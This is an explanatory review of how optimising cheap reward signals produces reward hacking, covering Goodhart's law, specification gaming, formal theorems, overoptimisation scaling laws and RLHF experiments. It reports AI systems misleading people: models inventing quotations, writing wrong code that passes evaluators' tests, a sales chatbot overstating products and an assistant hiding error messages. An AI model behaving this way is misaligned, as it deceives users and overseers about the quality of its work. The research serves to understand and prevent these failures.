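# How optimising local reward signals produces AI output that looks impressive but fails in use

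## What a local reward signal is and how it can mislead

Companies that build generative AI systems, which produce text, code, images or video on request, improve them by scoring their output. Training may require many thousands of scores, so each one has to be inexpensive. An inexpensive score usually reflects a narrow view of the output, such as how an answer strikes a reader in the first minute or whether a program passes a handful of tests. Such a score is a *local reward signal*. Developers optimise it as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what they actually want, which is *value in use*, or how well the output serves the person who relies on it over the time they rely on it.

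The proxy and the value in use are often correlated. A program that fails its tests, for example, is seldom useful. But the correlation can break down when a model is pushed hard towards the score, so that its scores rise while its work gets no better or even gets worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, by Skalse and colleagues (2022), defines it formally. The resulting output can impress whoever assigns the score and still not work for the person who has to use it.

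### How a model is optimised

A language model first learns by imitating large amounts of text, then examples of good answers, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to a set of reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

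An older and simpler system shows the arithmetic of one update. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles. For each article the model wrote two summaries, one by taking the likeliest word at every step ("greedy") and one by drawing words at random according to its own probabilities ("sampled"). A scoring function r then compared each with a reference summary, and training drove down this quantity:

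L = (r(greedy) − r(sampled)) × log p(sampled)

p(sampled) is the probability the model gave the sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, the bracket is negative, and lowering L makes the sampled summary more probable. If it scores lower, the bracket is positive, and lowering L makes it less probable. The model learns about quality in this step only through r, so when r is too high for a bad summary, the update still makes that summary more probable.

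In selection, developers produce many outputs, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the model itself. They can also select among whole models. OpenAI says that before a launch it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Selection can do as much damage as training. Suppose one output in a hundred contains an error that makes the scorer rank it above every sound output. Someone who receives a single output gets such an error 1% of the time, but someone who receives the best-scoring of a hundred gets one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). The scorer is the same in both cases, and the error is more frequent only because the search is more thorough. *Overoptimisation* means continuing the search past the point where value in use starts to fall. *Categorizing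 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word a little more broadly, for pushing a metric until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful".

### Where the scores come from

The most direct source of a reward signal is a person, who clicks a thumbs-up or says which of two answers is better. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict what people would prefer, and use its scores instead. Training an AI model to produce outputs that score highly is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

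To get from choices to scores, researchers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends on the difference in worth G between them:

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The constant β sets how reliably the rater picks the better output. If two outputs are equally good, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. With β at 1, the rater has about a 73% chance of picking an output that is better by one point. Fitting a reward model means finding scores that reproduce the raters' choices. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that real people do not choose this way and that the assumption is somewhat generous.

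A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's output in place of a human rater. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B play the customers of a shopping chatbot and pick the better of two conversations. Developers may also give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The judge checks each criterion and adds up the results into a score.

Automated tests for code run the program and compare its output with the expected output. The system can run *visible tests* while it works, but developers withhold *hidden tests* and use them only to grade the finished code.

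These sources build on one another. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three layers: what the developers want (a correct program, say), what a person with limited time would approve, and the automatic reward that training uses in that person's place. In their programming experiment, they first observed people checking code, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then built a training reward that a program earned by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, out of 34 on average. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and more strongly than the full set of tests did (0.49). It imitated human judgement rather well, so it also missed errors that people miss.

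Developers mix several reward signals. OpenAI says it tries to capture correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and concedes that each signal "has its quirks".

### Three senses of "local"

A reward signal is local in time when the score arrives before the consequences do. For example, a shopper may leave the store delighted with the salesperson, then find out at home that the television is the wrong one. Liang and colleagues produced nearly the same situation with a small chatbot. The customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had, but the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did. They argue that a customer who rates a conversation as it ends is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and that the chatbot's own words have shaped that prediction. Overly optimistic advice therefore earns a better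 rating than accurate advice when customers give the rating before using the product. OpenAI made a similar diagnosis of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

A reward signal is local in scope when it scores only one feature, or one task at a time. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse*, a lecture on badly chosen targets, describes a financial firm's helpline where agents earned bonuses for keeping to a set number of minutes per query. They soon hit the target fairly accurately, but it did not measure whether callers got any help. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a similar case, in which a robot arm was meant to put a red toy brick on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm flipped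 the brick over instead of stacking it.

Finally, a signal can be local in view, meaning that the score depends only on what the evaluator can see. A teacher who sees only a page of right answers cannot tell whether the pupil learned the material or copied a classmate. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a camera. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping.

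In a software example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant tries to install some programs for a user. The installation fails, but the assistant has made the computer discard the error message, so the user sees a clean screen. This could mean that nothing has happened yet or that something went wrong out of sight. If users tend to read a clean screen optimistically, their feedback rewards hiding the error.

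One signal can be local in several of these senses. For example, when someone gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's answer about some web pages, they rate the answer before acting on it and without having seen the pages.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote the version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are called Goodhart's law.

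OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known machine case. Clark and Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route, and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

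Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public list of such cases in 2018, and by 2020 it held around 60. She and her colleagues call the behaviour *specification gaming*, a near-synonym of reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They argue that better systems won't necessarily outgrow the problem. When a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss the loophole and settle for something close to what the designer meant, while a strong one may find it. They acknowledge that the same inventiveness produces excellent and surprising solutions when the specification is right, and that nobody has an objective way to distinguish such solutions from specification gaming.

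Paulus and colleagues found the same problem in text summarisation. They trained a model on ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Training on ROUGE alone raised the main score from 38.30 to 41.16. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles, with five raters for each summary, without knowing which model had written them. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. The ROUGE-trained model's summary of one motor-racing story trailed off into "In. . . And. ." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE, while the earlier model's quite readable summary of the same story scored 41.58.

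Paulus and colleagues fixed this by mixing the ROUGE reward with the original imitation objective. That raised readability to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, with a ROUGE score of 39.87, so the model that wrote the best summaries had a lower ROUGE score than the model that wrote the worst. In their abstract, they quote the 41.16 score next to the claim that people preferred their model's summaries, although the two results come from different models.

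These earlier cases differ from the present problem because anyone who watched the boat or read the summaries would have noticed the failure. Wen and colleagues point out that both systems exploited an automatic reward without misleading human evaluators, who could have rejected the result. Clark and Amodei suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Putting human approval into the reward does remove failures that are obvious to a human, but it leaves the ones that raters miss.

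### Four explanations for work that impresses and then fails

A coding system may write a program that passes every test and breaks a week later. One explanation is reward hacking, in which training or selection on tests of this kind favoured passing the tests over working correctly. At least three other causes can produce the same failure.

The system may have lacked the skill to write the program without a bug. If so, it produced the best program it could, and better reward design would not have helped that week.

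A check can also be faulty, with tests so thin that almost any attempt passes or so badly written that they reject correct work. Its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs it accepts as right, can be high for every system it grades, including those never trained against it.

People may also have forwarded poor work for reasons of their own, such as a deadline. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that promotion systems may push academics towards visible, measurable work over equally valuable work that is harder to count, and that some academics go along with this defensively, to survive. An employee who forwards an unread AI report because their manager counts reports is in a similar position. The manager's count is also a proxy, but the employee is the one responding to it, so retraining the model would not change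 the employee's behaviour.

Telling a reward hack from an honest mistake is hard even in a laboratory. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable check and one secure check. A program that passes the exploitable check and fails the secure one looks like a hack, but many of these programs were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable check had too few tests to catch. One small model, Qwen 3 4B, seemed to exploit the problems with too few tests largely because its honest code missed unusual cases.

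The same project suggests that a flawed reward does not always produce hacking. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit the checks, if they learned at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and the secure score grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that gap came from ordinary bugs. Lack of ability does not fully explain this. After EleutherAI trained two larger models on examples of exploits, both could find about 35% of a new set of exploits when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in roughly a quarter of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

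Any evidence on this subject, whether a theorem, a training run, a benchmark or a workplace complaint, should therefore be judged by which of the four explanations it helps to tell apart. Grading a model on the same tasks before and after training helps to separate optimisation from a lack of skill, because a model that never had the skill would fail both times. Regrading the work with a stricter check can show that the original check was faulty, but not how the bad work came about. A single bad report in somebody's inbox doesn't separate any of the explanations, because the model may have learned to please or may never have had the skill, and the sender may not have read the report.

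## What theory predicts when a partial measure is optimised

Theory can show whether optimising a score would be enough to make a program fail, even when the system that wrote it had the skill to do better, but it can't show why a particular program broke. Most of the results here compare a proxy, the score being optimised, with a *true reward*, meaning whatever the developer wants. A mathematician can write down the true reward in a model, but nobody can do that for a useful report or a maintainable program. The results therefore show what can happen under stated assumptions, and only experiments can show how often it does.

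### When a proxy is hackable

The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (the conference title of their 2022 paper). Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

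Their example is a household robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the robot can never earn more points by cleaning fewer rooms.

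That safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose only the attic earns points. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, averages 0.9 points and 1.9 clean rooms a day. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 point and leaves 1 room clean. Switching from the first routine to the second raises the score but nearly halves the number of clean rooms.

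Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same reward. So any proxy that simplifies the true reward in a non-trivial way is hackable, which means that one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

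The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards, another is worst under both, and a weighted coin decides which to follow. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 100%, both rewards rise steadily. Now suppose some other policy scores the same as the 40% mixture on the proxy and the 60% mixture on the true reward. Switching from that policy to the 50% mixture raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, each policy must match the same mixture on the proxy as on the true reward, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

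The theorem also covers policies that already score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, so considering only those doesn't avoid the problem. If only a finite list of policies is allowed, some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. But language models pick words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so their situation seems closer to the one the theorem covers.

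The theorem requires only that a bad pair of policies exist somewhere, whether or not training would ever reach them, so it does not predict that hacking will occur. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some conceivable policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

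*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, some proxy leads to catastrophe when optimised. The proxy in the proof is artificial, though, and according to the paper, the most natural proxies should do much better when they have to meet a strong accuracy condition.

### Why neglected qualities get worse

Optimising a proxy often harms the qualities it leaves out, and economists have long studied why. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares reward design to the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions the employer cannot fully observe, and cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on it. If pay depends on only part of a job, the rest competes with that part for the worker's limited hours. Every hour spent on the unrewarded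 work costs the worker money, so that work suffers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this as a theorem about AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them, fewer than L, in the objective. Because of a physical constraint, increasing one attribute beyond some point reduces another. A robot then improves the included attributes for as long as it can.

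If this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an unnamed attribute is above that level, the robot can score higher by giving up a little of that attribute and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so the process continues.

Their example is a content feed whose designer values the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

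Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the attributes a proxy omits can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level exactly when a condition on the trade-offs holds. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person remains satisfied. This result is not guaranteed if an enormous amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

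A proxy can also include a quality but give it too little weight. Suppose a hypothetical coding system divides at most 10 units of effort between visible polish, v, and robustness, h, so v + h ≤ 10. The reward is v + 0.5h, because raters notice polish more easily, and value in use is √(vh), because a program needs both.

| Polish v | Robustness h | Reward v + 0.5h | Value in use √(vh) |
|---|---|---|---|
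| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

While the system has spare effort, it can improve polish and robustness together, and the reward and the value in use both more than double. A developer watching this would have good reason to trust the reward. Once all the effort is in use, each unit moved from robustness to polish adds half a point of reward, and the system can keep raising the reward until the program is all polish and has no value in use.

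Raising the weight on robustness to 0.9 would only slow this down, since polish would still earn more reward per unit. At a weight of 1, every division of the full budget earns the same reward, and above 1 the system earns more by neglecting polish. No fixed weight makes the even split the single best choice, because a weighted sum lets more of one quality make up for less of the other, while the user needs both. The example assumes a hard limit on effort, and a system that could produce 10 units of each quality would have no reason to sacrifice either.

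This argument can also apply to time instead of effort. A chatbot can trade a customer's later satisfaction for a good rating now, a case Liang and colleagues analyse by comparing foresight with hindsight.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Admitting ignorance is a quality that many scores leave out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has probability p of being right. Then its expected scores are

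- guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- "I don't know": 0

When a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, guessing gives a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

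They then compare two models. Model A always signals when it is unsure, while Model B is similar but always guesses. If both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and B guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 40, B scores 70 and A scores 60. A developer who picks the more accurate model will therefore pick B, even though it gave its user 30 wrong answers and A gave none.

If each wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. B's total falls to 40 and A's stays at 60, so A scores higher.

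Grading incentives explain why confident errors persist, and Kalai and colleagues explain separately how they begin. In the first stage of training, a model learns from text and makes errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Wrong dates therefore come partly from missing knowledge, and grading doesn't reward admitting it. The argument about grading concerns only incentives, so it doesn't establish how much of a particular model's confident error comes from the way developers grade it.

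Training experiments suggest that the incentive matters. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training on it, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz. Its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers from a moderate reward for abstaining, particularly in larger models. A later section describes a legal model that learned to abstain.

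The PopQA reward is easy to hack in principle, because a model that said "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score and be useless. Qwen3-8B abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so training did not fully exploit this flaw.

### How true reward rises and then falls

These arguments don't establish when the damage starts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

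They measured distance from the starting model with the *KL divergence*. For each output of the optimised model, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

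Here n is the number of answers from which selection keeps the highest-scoring one, and the constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2, a divergence of 4, corresponds to about 147 samples. The first ten samples deliver 83% of that gain, and the next 137 add only 17%. Beyond that, each further sample lowers the gold score on average. The gain falls to 0.75 at about 22,000 samples and to zero at about 24 million, where the user would do as well with the model's first answer.

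Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The two methods need separate constants, and their distances are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They also warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

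Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the result of selecting from up to 60,000. Performance declined less with larger proxies. More training data also helped, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the idea that a bigger model always exploits a given reward faster, but it comes from only two sizes of an old model, and Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

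The gold model also limits what the curves can show, because its score stands in for people's approval. An answer that pleased everyone but failed in use would count as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want.

Later work has mostly extended these curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve. Longer answers often win such comparisons, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

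Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, behind the proxy. In their model, the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. If K is below log M, the developer is wasting information in the data, and if it is well above, the extra optimisation has nothing reliable to work with and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

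Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a log M curve explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes them. Both fit far better than curves proportional to M or √M. Under either curve, adding data helps slowly. The 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The tests used selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, leaving human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

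Selecting answers by an imperfect proxy can make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. A scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

### When proxies hold up and when they fail badly

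The kind of error a proxy makes matters more than its average size. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed (the bell curve) with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an output with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of any high score is luck. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality, and no amount of selection makes things worse. Since the gold scores in their experiments did fall, something other than independent normal error must have been at work. They suspect mainly that optimisation pushed outputs beyond anything the proxy had seen in training. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for instance, and go on rewarding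 length long after it stops helping.

Errors are more dangerous when they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In an invented example, two scorers measure quality that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One adds a normal error with a variance of 0.1. The other scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly and gives the remaining one, which is of average quality, a score of 10. Both sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.95 with quality, which most people would call excellent.

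If a developer selects the best of 10,000 outputs with the first scorer, the winner's expected quality is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. With the second scorer, the pool almost certainly contains an output with the mistaken score of 10, which wins, so the expected gain is practically zero. Selecting from only 100 outputs with the second scorer would have gained about 2.3 standard deviations. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs does not show how the proxy behaves on the unusual outputs that hard selection returns.

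Training can do the same damage as selection. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, and a judge that scores them γ points above good ones. Under a standard idealisation of training, optimisation pressure β multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ). If ε is 1 in 1,000 and γ is 1, slightly more than half of all outputs are bad when β is 7, and about 96% are bad when β is 10.

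Before training, that judge looks accurate. If the true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, its mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. An expert who checked 100 typical outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore argue for having experts label outputs that optimisation might favour, rather than typical ones.

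Besides rare errors, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause of decline, which can occur even when the scorer behaves as expected. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves in the proxy's direction. If that is within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, training improves both at first. When training reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face, which may lower the true reward. The budget line in the example of polish and robustness works like such a face.

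Karwowski and colleagues tested proxy optimisation in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. Drops were more likely when the angle between the two rewards was larger and when optimisation was stronger. The 19.3% depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models, but it fits the warning that hackable proxies are often not hacked. They use the same geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop.

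Developers commonly limit the KL divergence for a similar reason. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence worked like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at any given distance. Replacing the proxy may do more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot that would harm a person under a fixed objective can benefit them if they keep revising the objective as the world changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score if the constants stay the same in every round. However, new human labels cannot correct an error that the labellers keep making.

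How far a model has moved is also an imperfect guide to risk. Wahi compares changing a system's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt as ways of optimising it. The comparison is a calculation over five possible outputs and does not involve a language model. In one version, the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31. It rises to 0.68 with best-of-n selection, then falls towards 0.10 as the number of samples grows. It peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40 with a flexible method that stands in for weight training. A restricted method that stands in for prompt changes ends at 0.60, because its limits stop it concentrating entirely on the most overrated output.

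In the other version, the scorer overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. Selection and the flexible method lower the true reward from the start, and the restricted method, which had looked the safest of the three, ends at 0.04. Wahi concludes that no ranking of the methods holds in general. A cap on divergence keeps a system away from errors far from its starting point, but it offers little protection against an error already common in its output.

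## Training experiments in which people's approval is the reward

Gao and colleagues traced how quality rises and then falls under optimisation, but they used a large reward model in place of human judges, so their results do not show whether people would notice the fall. Researchers can test this by training a model to win people's approval, or an imitation of it, on tasks where the researchers already know the right answers, and then checking whether correctness rises with approval. Most of the experiments described here used small models, and much of the feedback came from simulated people.

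### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, with two tasks. The first was to answer questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The second was to solve programming problems from APPS, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

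The training reward had to approximate an evaluator's verdict. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments to QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompt. For programming, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests. They used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for code, each with about 7 billion parameters.

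Human evaluators then judged output from before and after this training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, assessed the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience assessed the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task, paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, and did not tell them which model had produced an answer. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

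| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it measures how convincing the errors were. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

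Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three experiments, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. However, the programming result rests on only ten people and barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

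Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. People judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than when approval was the reward. This control helps distinguish reward hacking from a lack of skill, because models from the same starting point improved when the reward measured what the researchers wanted.

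### What the convincing errors looked like

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the inventions were more plausible after RLHF. Before it, they were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. One question was about the possible benefits of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

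Readers could also spot the earlier model's errors from contradictions in its arguments, which might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting answer B. The trained model's arguments usually supported one answer throughout, but some contained a mistake about cause and effect that was too subtle for a reader to catch in three minutes.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. The evaluators' tests were new to the model, so it had learned something about the kind of test people write. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's passed 58.3% of the full test set and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators recognised that the earlier model's program was wrong because the fault was in a clearly separated checking function, where it was easy to find.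 They couldn't follow the trained model's tangle of nested loops and conditions, so they relied on their tests, all of which the program passed.

In the incorrect programs, training reduced the number of helper functions and made the code more complex. It also removed some of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A maintainer would want fewer such errors, but it also meant programmers had less warning that the rest of the program was wrong.

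Wen and colleagues tried to catch the errors with a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector is almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

### What the reward models could not see

The reading results have a serious problem because the reward models never saw the passage. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues lists the reward models' inputs as the question, the possible answers and the model's argument. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that this was true of both reward models during training.

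The model in training also saw little of the passage. The code cut off the text after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86–88% of the cut versions didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Before training, the model picked answer B 88.5% of the time. In the team's reruns, the trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

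A model with this little information can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't identify correct answers, so training can only improve its arguments. The wrong answers in the reading task therefore came largely from missing information, though optimisation is probably why they became more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell somewhat. Next they gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

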